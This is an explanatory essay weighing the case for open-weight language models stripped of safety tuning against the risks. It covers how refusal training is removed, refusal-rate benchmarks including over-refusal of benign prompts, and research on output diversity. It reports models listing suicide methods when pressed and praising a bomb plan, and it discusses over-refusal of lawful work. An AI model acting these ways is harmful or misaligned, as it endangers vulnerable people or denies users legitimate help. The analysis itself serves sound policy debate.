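# Should open language models be left unconstrained for creative and contrarian work? The case for it and the risks of removing safety tuning

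## What an unconstrained language model is

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Most people know language models as chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers train them to refuse some requests. An unconstrained language model has had little or no such training, so it will try to do what a user asks, whether that is writing a love poem or helping with a bomb.

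People disagree about whether such models should stay available. Novelists want convincing killers, and people with unpopular opinions want a drafting tool that will argue their side. The same tool also works for somebody who wants malware or child abuse material. The dispute is mainly about models that people can download and keep, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers decides what it will answer and can change the rules overnight. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* describes downloadable models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, grants much of this, saying that open models spread power and make a lot of safety research possible. He also warns that copies spread permanently and that nobody can reliably monitor what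 people do with them.

### Weights, and who holds them

What people download is mostly a very large file of numbers. These are the weights: training sets them, and they determine what the model outputs. A small model has a few billion and the largest have a trillion or more. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so users send text in and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Somebody who runs it on hardware they control has a local model, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. (Plenty of people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead. That company can watch and filter just as OpenAI can.)

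Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data or history, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and a copy of the model from each stage of training for its Olmo 3 family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out that the Chinese company Alibaba published only the finished version of its comparable model, Qwen 3 32B, and not the base version. The options for making an unconstrained model depend on which stages the developer published.

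### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. It gets a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so the penalty is close to zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then on a batch of long documents. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some example instructions into the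 selected material, so even this "raw" model had already been trained on some examples of what an assistant's answers look like.

The next stage, instruction tuning, uses the same calculation on example requests paired with good answers, and the penalty usually counts only the words of the answer. After enough examples, the model answers a question instead of continuing the text with more questions.

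The next stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same request. A human or automated rater has marked the better answer in each pair, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

Developers follow this order by convention, and some depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how these later stages change a model, used the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning.

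Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to decline or limit harmful requests. It is seldom a separate step, and the Olmo 3 overview lists none. Developers typically mix examples of refusals into the instruction data and mark the refusal as the better answer in some of the preference pairs. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "legions of workers" who teach commercial models when and how to refuse. Tuned models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of lawful, harmless requests.

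Training the large Olmo 3 model took about 56 days, roughly 47 of them on the base model and 9 on everything after it. Training time is a crude measure, but this split fits the evidence that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites for the view that models learn most of their core knowledge during text prediction and that removing it afterwards is hard. If so, safety tuning mainly changes what information a model will provide, and the chemistry it learned from the internet remains in the model.

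### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Safety tuning trains a model to refuse some requests. This safeguard is stored in the weights, so copying the file copies it too. Companies that host models also add safeguards outside the weights. Separate programs scan requests and answers and block what looks dangerous, staff look for patterns of misuse, and the company can close accounts or ask customers who they are.

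A user who downloads a model can remove all of the outer layer. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but they call the filter trivial for a local user to disable, since it is a separate program on the user's own computer. The inner layer takes more effort to remove. Still, they conclude that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so developers can at most hope to make this laborious.

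A developer also can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, gets more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI couldn't have reversed a bad release of that model the same way, because a corrected version would reach only the people who chose to download it.

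Test results for a closed model accessed over the internet may therefore reflect both the weights and the filters, while results for a downloaded model reflect the weights and whatever filters the tester chose to leave on.

### Four things that go by the same name

People use "unconstrained" or "uncensored" for at least four different products.

A base model has had no assistant training of any kind, so it has no safety tuning and isn't trained to follow instructions. If someone types a request, the model may continue with a second request, because documents that begin with one often do. People steer it by writing the opening of the document they want.

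To make an assistant without refusals, a developer takes a base model and instruction-tunes it on examples that contain no refusals. In an early case reported by DailyAI, the researcher Eric Hartford, who thinks there are good arguments for such models, trained a base model from the French company Mistral on data with "all alignment stripped out". Hermes 4 is a larger and milder example. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) tuned it on about 5 million examples and describe it in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* as "neutrally-aligned". On their own refusal test, where a higher score means fewer refusals, it scored 57.1, against 51.3 for xAI's Grok 4 and 11.34 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Hermes 4 therefore scored only a little higher than Grok 4, an ordinary commercial product, and fell well short of answering everything.

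A refusal-removed model is a finished assistant that someone altered after release so that it rarely refuses. Thousands of these models exist. The change is meant to leave the rest of the assistant intact, including its knowledge and manner.

Finally, there are permissively tuned commercial models, which companies train in the normal way but tune to refuse few requests. Refusal rates vary widely between companies. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same biological research prompts to several models and collected 180 answers from each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Claude also refused 91.7% of the prompts in the benign group. These rates depend heavily on how the prompts are framed. Under one alternative framing, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7%. Mistral Large 3's willingness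 to discuss research biology also doesn't establish that it would help anyone build a weapon.

The labels are a poor guide to behaviour. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) measured how often models fulfilled unsafe requests. Tuning alone made a big difference between two assistants built on the same base model. Mistral's own complied with 55.91% of the requests, and one that an outside developer had tuned to be uncensored complied with 85.00%. But an earlier, smaller assistant that Mistral released as a regular product complied with 90.23%. Although these models are old now, labels are probably still unreliable.

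### One novelist, one essayist and one bomb-maker

The entries below cover three requests: a murderer's monologue for a novel, an essay in favour of a policy that most people reject, and instructions for a weapon. The entries are inferred from how each kind of model is made, not from tests, and individual models will differ.

| | Murderer's monologue | Essay for an unpopular policy | Instructions for a weapon |
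|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continues an opening that the user supplies, sometimes in a striking voice, and may wander off | Continues a supplied headline and first lines, and may drift to the other side | May continue a supplied opening with text that resembles a technical document, with no guarantee of accuracy |
| Assistant trained without refusals | Writes it as asked | Argues the side requested | Attempts an answer, right or wrong |
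| Refusal-removed model | Writes it in the original assistant's manner | Argues the side requested, perhaps with the original's habitual caveats | Attempts an answer from whatever the original assistant learned |
| Permissively tuned commercial model | Usually writes it | Usually argues the side requested, perhaps with a note on the opposing view | Usually refuses, or an outside filter blocks the answer |

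The commercial model differs from the other three in the right-hand column, where it refuses the bomb-maker. If it actually writes the monologue and the essay, the novelist and the essayist lose nothing from that refusal. The case for the other three then has to rest on occasions when the commercial model does not give the writers what they need, or on reasons that have little to do with refusals, such as privacy.

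A model's willingness to comply is also very weak evidence of its skill. Ettinger and colleagues compare the latest large Olmo 3 model with its predecessor, Olmo 2, which has the same number of weights and comes from the same institute. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, Olmo 2 scored 4.6% and the Olmo 3 model scored 80.6%. A change in refusals can't explain a gap that large. Given the three requests, a weak model with no refusals may produce a dull monologue, an essay that strays from its argument by the third paragraph, and weapon instructions that are wrong. The wrong instructions are some comfort, but not one to rely on as models improve.

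Output diversity is a separate property: if the novelist asks for the monologue twenty times, it is how much the twenty answers differ from one another. A base model learned from the writing of millions of people and can continue text in many of their voices. Preference tuning pushes a model towards the sort of answer that raters like, so there is reason to suspect that an assistant's twenty murderers will sound alike. A refusal-removed model has been through that same tuning. Its maker set out to remove the refusals, so more interesting monologues would be a lucky side effect. A novelist who wants strangeness might therefore do better with a base model, even one that nobody has called uncensored, if they can tolerate its tendency to drift from the prompt.

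### How good the downloadable models are

A more capable open-weight model is a better collaborator for a novelist, but it is also potentially more dangerous in the hands of a bomb-maker. The best open-weight models are now months behind the strongest closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this method, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In a May analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities with its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

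The true gap may be larger. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, as American export controls restrict their developers' access to chips and American companies make their models harder to imitate. The lag also varies by subject, and is six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

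These figures all describe the largest open-weight models, which need far more memory than a home computer has. Models that can run on a single good consumer graphics card take slightly longer to catch up with the frontier. As of August 2025, they were matching frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

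## The arguments for leaving local models free

A model that runs on a home computer may be a year behind the best ones, but for a lot of work that hardly matters. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel points out that a taco recipe doesn't require a model capable of research mathematics, and that small open-weight models have apparently become useful for programming too. They may also be good enough for attackers. Raffel mentions a recent AI worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that apparently combines a mediocre local model with sophisticated supporting software.

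People can own a useful model that nobody supervises, and advocates give four main reasons why they should also be free to own one that rarely refuses. They argue that no single set of values is correct, so groups should choose their own; that refusals block lawful work; that a tool should obey its owner; and that whoever deploys a model should choose its limits.

Eric Hartford, the former Microsoft engineer behind the Dolphin models, has made most of these arguments. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* quotes him at length and reports that the venture capital firm paid for the computing Dolphin needed. It isn't always clear whether he is arguing that people may run such a model, that they may distribute it to strangers, or that they should prefer it to an ordinary assistant. These are separate claims, and neither of the first two implies the third.

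### Letting each group choose its values

Hartford argues that every assistant reflects somebody's values, and he thinks ChatGPT reflects those of American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive lean. He denies that any single set of values is correct, and adds that even if one were, OpenAI would have no special claim to pick it. He concludes that every group deserves its own model, including Republicans, Democrats, Muslims and Christians.

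His starting point holds up fairly well. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten widely used models for material critical of various governments. Nicolas Suzor reports in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests about repressive governments, such as China's or Saudi Arabia's, as about permissive ones, such as Japan's or Chile's. This suggests that their refusals aren't neutral, though the pattern is odd for products supposedly shaped by American liberalism. Jacob Mchangama's team at The Future of Free Speech put 268 prompts to popular models and often found inconsistent standards. Mchangama wants completely open-source AI, because whoever owns a model shapes what its users can learn. Some people who worry about the opposite bias also want openness. Abeba Birhane, who studies racism and sexism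 in training data, told 404 Media that outsiders can at least inspect an open system, whereas they can find out very little about OpenAI's.

Hartford doesn't need the premise that no set of values is correct, because someone who firmly believes in moral truth can still object to one company settling it for everybody else. The premise also supports less than he wants it to. Catholic charities and Planned Parenthood disagree about abortion, but presumably neither wants its chatbot to help with a nerve agent. Their disagreement is a reason to let each of them choose how a model talks about abortion, but not to drop the limits they share.

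However, a hate group is also an interest group, and it may not share those limits. Hartford published a version of this objection himself. For *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to attack his position and then defend it. He wrote only the introduction, in which he calls his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4's attack included the argument that extremists could use a model to spread their ideology. Its defence was that law enforcement should handle such misuse, and that restricting the tool might suppress controversial speech.

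This is a decent reply when the extremists are writing pamphlets, because other people can answer a public pamphlet and prosecutors can act on one that breaks the law. It's much weaker when they are planning an attack, because nobody else sees what they ask a local model and the police may find out too late.

A more basic problem is that removing refusals doesn't give a group its own model. A Muslim charity that downloads a refusal-removed model gets some company's assistant with most of its refusals removed and its other behavior intact. To get a model with the charity's values, somebody would have to tune one on the charity's texts and preferences, and the result might well refuse more than ChatGPT does. The argument from plurality therefore supports having many models with different limits, but gives little support to having a model with none.

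### Many models or many views

The argument from plurality draws on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of hearing dissent. Mill thought that silencing an opinion harms everyone, including the people who reject it. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is right, and the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it if the opinion is wrong. He also argued that anyone who suppresses an opinion because it's false is assuming that they can't be mistaken.

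Mill was writing about governments that decide which arguments people may hear. A chatbot that won't draft an essay is a much milder obstacle, since its user can still write the essay. A model's output also may not be the kind of thing Mill wanted to protect. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it isn't protected speech, because nobody communicates through it. This might matter in an American court, but it wouldn't defeat Mill's argument, which is largely about what the audience loses.

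Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, apply Mill's argument to language models. Their review collects evidence that people who use the same few models come to write and think more alike. In controlled experiments, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. In another experiment, volunteers wrote about social media with help from a model that researchers had engineered to favour one side. Their writing tended to follow the model's slant, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way.

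The review gives several causes for this. Training data overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and training amplifies whatever is common in the data. (The next section covers measurements of how far later tuning narrows a model's own writing.) A few platforms also serve most users. Sourati and colleagues consider this politically dangerous because the platforms' owners could quietly steer what huge numbers of people read and write.

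They want developers to treat human variety as a criterion when designing and testing models, but they do not propose removing safety tuning. The remedies they discuss include personalized models and systems in which several models debate. They also concede that variety has drawbacks, since people need some common ground to coordinate.

It is unclear whether their evidence favours having many different models or only having access to many different views. If access is enough, a single good model might do, provided it can argue each side well. Hartford's exchange with GPT-4, a commercial model with safety tuning, is a small example. The model wrote the case against uncensored models and then, when he asked, the case for them. But the two essays are suspiciously alike. Both make five numbered points in the same reasonable tone and end by recommending balance.

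A model told to argue a view wouldn't have satisfied Mill, who says in *On Liberty* that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. Sourati and colleagues report that models told to speak for a particular group often produce a caricature. One model, asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, began by mentioning that it might not be able to visually observe the US-Mexican border. So there's a reasonable case for using models from different developers, trained on different material, as well as for reading books and talking to people. Thousands of altered copies of the same few assistants would add much less, since they inherit those assistants' training.

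Hartford's version of plurality could even work against Mill's aims. If Republicans wrote only with a Republican model and Democrats only with a Democratic one, there would be a greater variety of models, but each person would probably meet fewer opposing arguments than before. The experiment with the slanted model suggests that each group's opinions would also drift further towards its own side.

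### Refusals that block lawful work

The argument from lawful use is more practical. Assistants refuse some requests that are legal and worthwhile, and a model that doesn't refuse would answer them. Novelists are the usual example of people who would benefit, but people who study the dangers of these models have given others. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, said that models without guardrails help to catch bad actors and to do cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that law enforcement might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

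Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR he objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says "creates a stifling intellectual climate". If he's right, counting refusals would understate the damage, because people who expect a refusal stop asking. His complaint is plausible, and it will become more so as companies build models into search engines and word processors. For now, though, it's one developer's description of the climate he works in, and he offers no way to measure it.

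Lawful use is a good argument against over-refusal, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a model that refuses nothing. A developer can train a model to write murder scenes but still refuse to plan a real one. Users can also switch products. Mistral Large 3 almost never refused the biology prompts in *RefusalBench* that Claude nearly always refused. An advocate can answer that a permissive company might tighten its rules, and that a security researcher may not want to send a client's secrets to any company. These are good reasons to want a local model, but they are reasons to want one without refusals only if ordinary local models refuse the work.

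A lawful request can also be dangerous. When 404 Media's reporter asked about methods of suicide, ChatGPT declined to answer. A small Dolphin model gave a warning and a suicide hotline number, but listed methods when the reporter insisted. Only the person asking is at risk here. For such cases, Mill says in *On Liberty* that we should warn people of the danger and then let them decide, which is more or less what Dolphin did. But Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to reflect properly. Many people who ask a chatbot about suicide in the middle of the night must fall under one of these exceptions, and the model can't reliably identify them.

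Weidmann's answer to worries about misuse is that an AI model is a tool, much like a search engine, and that criminals use tools. Hunter's experience suggests that models differ from search engines in an important way, because they can encourage the user. He told NPR that some altered models respond cheerfully to a plan for a bomb and praise the idea, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other company. Weidmann could fairly reply that the cheerfulness probably comes from the original assistant's training, so a more careful maker could remove it and keep the information. That would fix the encouragement, but the bomb-maker would still have the instructions.

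Curiosity is a lawful use too, but curious people need true answers. The reporter also asked why some races have lower IQs than others. ChatGPT refused. One of Hartford's models called the subject controversial and then said there was some evidence for the claim, while another said that scientific research didn't support it. These were small models from 2023, and newer ones are surely better informed. Still, two "uncensored" models from the same developer contradicted each other, so the label didn't guarantee candour or accuracy. GPT-4 had objected, in an exchange Hartford published, that compliance shouldn't be the only measure of a model's usefulness. Its defence was that "helpful" and "accurate" are often subjective, which is reasonable for a poem but not for a question of fact.

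### The owner's claim to obedience

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford wrote, in a passage that 404 Media quotes. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he doesn't see why a model on his own machine should argue with him. The premises seem to be that owners may decide what their tools do, that a local model is a tool, and that the person running it owns it. (The last premise is shakier than it looks, since people download many models under a licence that sets conditions.)

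Even if all of this is true, it doesn't entitle the owner to an obedient model. Owning a car with a speed limiter may give the driver the right to remove it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make cars without one. Likewise, ownership could be a reason not to interfere with someone who alters a model at home, but developers would remain free to release only models that refuse, and to make those refusals as hard to remove as they can.

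Owning a tool has also never settled what people may do to others with it. Hartford owns his knife, but he may not slash his neighbour's tyres with it. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill holds people accountable to society for conduct that harms others, but not for conduct that concerns only themselves. A novelist who generates a torture scene on a laptop and deletes it harms nobody, so "it's my computer" is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop them. A scammer who uses the same model to write phone scripts can't give that answer, because the scam takes other people's savings.

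The dispute exists mostly because developers can't tell these two users apart. A local model sends nothing back to them, so any safeguard in the weights has to apply to both the novelist and the scammer. The question is how much inconvenience the novelist should accept to make things harder for the scammer. The answer depends on how many scammers there are and how much the safeguards hinder them, not on who owns the laptop.

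GPT-4's attack on Hartford's position included the point that AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society. Its defence of the position compared AI to a car instead, since we let people drive, set rules, and hold drivers responsible when they break them. But this comparison is awkward for an advocate of unconstrained models, because it would support putting requirements on users like those governments put on motorists, who must pass a test, register their cars and buy insurance.

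Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that no general-purpose device, whether a computer or a pen, can be made incapable of harm. A law that requires models to be safe would have to keep them out of people's hands, and Howard fears that this would concentrate power so severely that it could destroy society. He would regulate how people use AI rather than how they develop it. His argument is a serious objection to any law that requires a guarantee of safety. It's less convincing against safeguards that only make misuse harder, which can be worth having even if a determined person can get around them.

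Raffel's *Small, personalized language models* (2025) makes the most attractive case for owning a model, and very little of it has to do with whether models refuse requests. Raffel argues that companies withdraw versions their customers rely on and hide much of how their systems work. A person with a local model has more control over it and can see more of how it's used. Running models on home computers would also spread out the demand for electricity that data centres concentrate.

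Raffel argues that when a company replaces a worker with an AI service, the worker's pay in effect goes to the service's provider. He would like a "Colin model" that reproduces his voice and reflects his tastes, and that other people could use only by working with him. The model would then make him more valuable instead of replacing him. He admits that someone would have to stop thieves from copying such models, and that setting up any local model is still a nuisance.

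But Raffel worries more about malicious use than about any of these inconveniences. He doesn't think developers should keep models closed, which he compares to throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Instead, he wants much more research into safeguards that resist tampering. He doubts these can ever be perfect, so the aim would be to make removing them too expensive to be worthwhile. So one of the best advocates of personal local models wants their safety tuning to be harder to remove, which would still allow a "Colin model" that writes like him.

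### Limits added by whoever deploys the model

Hartford told 404 Media that he doesn't oppose alignment, by which he means the values and limits that developers train into a model. He thinks the organisation offering a service should add these, and that the underlying assistant should come without them. Disney and Planned Parenthood could then each set their own limits. Programmers call this composability, which means building a system from separate parts that can be combined or replaced.

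Letting the organisation that deploys a model set its limits works only if those limits can be separated from the rest of the model and the organisation is better placed than the developer to choose them. The second condition often holds. A children's entertainment company knows its audience and has a reputation to lose, and a police trainer has good reasons to want answers that the children's company would never allow.

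Alignment is hard to separate from instruction tuning. Hartford says he is simply putting the two in different layers, yet his Dolphin model produced a suicide warning and a hotline number before anyone had added an alignment layer. The warning might have come from the base model or from the examples he used for tuning, but either way some of the old values remained. Instruction tuning also requires someone to decide which answers are good enough for the model to learn from.

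The bigger problem is that the argument doesn't fit local models very well. Disney adds limits to protect its customers and itself. When somebody downloads a model to use at home, the person who would add the limits is the person they would restrain. A parent might install a filter for a teenager, but someone who wants to make a bomb won't restrict his own model. Hartford's examples are all organisations that serve other people. Composability would be a strong argument if they were the only ones who could get the version without limits, but he publishes his models for everyone.

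His best reply is that he isn't adding dangerous knowledge. He told 404 Media that the information was already in the base model, so anyone with the skill and the computing power could have done the same. In other words, he thinks the marginal risk is small. It may have been in 2023, when he was working with weak models. But if Raffel is right that a high enough cost would put off some attackers, a free, finished model that works immediately will bring some of them back. How many is an empirical question, and knowing that the information was already in the base model doesn't answer it.

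### Running, distributing and preferring

The right to run such a model is the easiest of the three conclusions to defend. Someone who writes a gruesome story on their own computer affects nobody else, and enforcing a ban would mean inspecting what people keep on their private machines. If they use the model to defraud somebody, the police can charge them with fraud. The case weakens as models become more capable, because punishment afterwards is a poor remedy if a model has helped someone kill thousands of people. A society can reasonably let anyone own a chemistry textbook but forbid them to keep nerve gas, and which of these a model more closely resembles depends on what it can do.

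Uploading a model differs from running one at home because the uploader is acting on behalf of people they will never meet. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in 10,000 would do serious harm with the model. A person running a copy at home is almost certainly not that user, but if 100,000 different people download the model, the uploader should expect about ten of them to do serious harm.

Mill considers a similar case in *On Liberty*, the sale of poisons. If people used poison only for murder, he says, it would be right to ban its sale. Since it also has innocent uses, he would have the seller label the bottle and record the buyer's name, address and purpose. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make honest purchases too difficult. A model's distributor could easily add a label, but a register of buyers would be less useful because the first buyer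 can give away any number of copies. It's therefore hard to say what Mill would have concluded about open models.

Weidmann told NPR that if unrestricted AI is available only to the powerful, this "will lock in power structures forever", so he is making sure his tool will remain available even if hosting sites take down the altered models. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and it's probably the best argument for open weights in general. But governments and large companies are powerful mainly because they have money, staff, data centres and better models than the public can download. A refusal-removed model on a laptop gives a citizen none of these. An activist does need a model that will criticise the government, but an ordinary open-weight model may well do that with its other safeguards in place.

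None of the four arguments shows that anyone should prefer an unconstrained model. Groups might be entitled to their own models and still choose ones with many limits. An owner may have the right to remove a model's refusals but end up with a model that is worse at helping them write. Having the right to run two models doesn't help a novelist decide which one produces better and less predictable prose.

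## Whether tuning narrows a model's writing, and whether removing refusals widens it

A novelist choosing between two models wants prose that is both better and less predictable, but a model can offer one without the other. Psychologists usually call work creative when it is both new and good at what it's for. A page of random letters is new, and a competent sonnet about roses may be good, but neither would count as creative. Output diversity is separate from creativity, since a model could invent twenty fictional murderers who differ from each other but are all clichés.

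Diversity is the easiest of these to measure because a program can do most of the measuring. Researchers send a model the same request many times, and a second model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of answers, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the lists have little in common. Some researchers report 1 minus the average over all pairs as the diversity score. Others group answers that are similar enough and count the groups. Ten metaphors for time, for example, would count as two ideas if some compared time to a river and the rest compared it to a thief.

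The number of distinct answers a study finds depends heavily on what the researcher treats as similar. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, collected ten answers to each of 790 factual questions from a tuned model. Grouping the answers by shared wording put all ten in one group for 40% of the questions, and grouping them by meaning did so for 79%. The wording results also look odd, because the share of single-group questions rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold for shared wording goes up from 0.3 to 0.5, and a stricter threshold should lower it. Comparisons between models at one fixed threshold are probably safer than the absolute figures.

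*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) also points out that these scores usually lack a human comparison. People who answer the same question repeat each other too, so a low score doesn't show that a model's writing is less varied than that of a group of human writers.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, people wrote more creative stories with GPT-4's help than on their own, according to a Duke University article on AI and creativity. But the stories written with help were also more similar to one another, according to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Individual writers had little reason to give up the help, since it improved their own stories.

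Later experiments on related questions suggest that the gain is mostly in quality and that the loss of variety isn't inevitable. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), 351 people rated metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. They scored novelty and surprise separately from how apt the metaphor was and how well the writer explained it. Ideas from an AI helped everyone write more apt metaphors, but they clearly increased novelty only for people writing in their first language, mainly the least novel writers among them. People writing in a second language gained almost no novelty. They had already contributed the most variety, with metaphors of about the same individual quality.

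*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared three ways of working with a model on an idea. People's ideas became more similar to each other when the model took the lead, and slightly more similar when it offered suggestions. They became more varied when it only asked questions. A chatbot that asks a novelist what the murderer is afraid of may therefore add more variety than one that writes the scene, regardless of what either chatbot refuses to write.

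### Base models against the assistants built on them

Doshi and Hauser's writers used a finished assistant, so their experiment couldn't show whether tuning was responsible for the sameness. West and Potts (2025) tested this more directly in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built on it. One assistant had only instruction tuning, one had preference tuning as well, and the other two were finished assistants trained with different recipes. They used versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

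The first tasks called for random answers. Each model was asked for a whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 answers. The base models came fairly close to choosing all the numbers equally often, though they chose 7 slightly more than the rest. The assistants chose 7 far more often, and Meta's own assistant chose it most of the time. The assistants also avoided repeats, as people tend to when they make up random numbers. A truly random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, as the base models' lists did, but the assistants' lists most often contained none.

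In a game of hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place, and a program that could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random hider would escape roughly 85% of the time. The larger base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, the instruction-tuned version in 53.1%, the version with preference tuning in 34.9%, and Meta's assistant in 31.0%. Against a similar program in rock paper scissors, every model lost more often than it won, but the base models lost by the smallest margin. The assistants also became more predictable after a win or a tie, as people often do.

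West and Potts also held poetry contests, because a model that hides well may not write good poems. The large base model and the two finished assistants each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Paid participants made 720 comparisons between random pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference. They rated a poem by the base model most original in all four contests and most pleasant in none, and they preferred its poem in only one. One of its coffee poems ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a poem by one of the assistants calls coffee "a soothing friend".

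Four contests is a small sample. If the three models had been equally likely to win each one, the base model would still have won all four about once in 81 tries. Judging each model by its best poem out of five also favors a model whose quality varies widely. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference. That might be fine for a novelist who is happy to read twenty drafts and keep one, but it doesn't show that base models write better. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also cites work by Alexander Shypula and colleagues finding that preference-tuned models can beat base models when quality counts as well as diversity. If creativity means novelty together with quality, the evidence that base models are more creative is quite a bit weaker than the evidence that they are more varied.

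Switching between assistants may not restore the variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 requests from real users that had many acceptable answers. Individual models kept giving similar responses, and different models' responses were also strikingly similar to each other. Emily Wenger, an engineer at Duke, draws the same conclusion from a separate study and says that models are less creative than humans as a population.

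### Where in training the narrowing starts

Whether altering an assistant could recover the lost variety depends partly on which stage of training removed it, and researchers disagree about that.

Liu attributes the narrowing to preference tuning. On 200 of the factual questions, the answers from the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B all fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the assistant version. By Liu's count, diversity fell by a factor of 2.6. Liu then tested another family of models at each training stage to find which one was responsible. The single-group share was zero in the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after preference tuning. With 200 questions, the rise during preference tuning is only from three questions to eight, which is weak evidence. In a second family tested this way, only one question out of 200 had a single group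 of answers by the end of training, so the effect varies a lot between training recipes.

The questions are also poorly suited to measuring creativity. They come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and a model that gives the same correct answer ten times is performing well. Some of the base model's extra variety presumably comes from wrong answers. Grouping answers by shared wording is another problem, because two answers can make the same point in different words.

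Fortier and colleagues think the narrowing appears earlier and that its source is earlier still. They took 100 of the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from four models at successive stages of tuning. After instruction tuning alone, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and many read like paraphrases of each other. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning raised the similarity only modestly. However, these requests were already known to produce similar answers, and the comparison excluded the base models because they don't follow instructions, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity instruction tuning caused.

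In a more informative experiment, Fortier and colleagues next instruction-tuned a small Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, but none on the five topics they planned to test. They then requested 100 metaphors on each topic, and the model favoured one image for four of the five. Next they added one example of an implausible image for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich image and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. A single example of an image the model already favoured had much more effect, raising that image's share to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. For time, they had to repeat the implausible image five to seven times before the model began using it.

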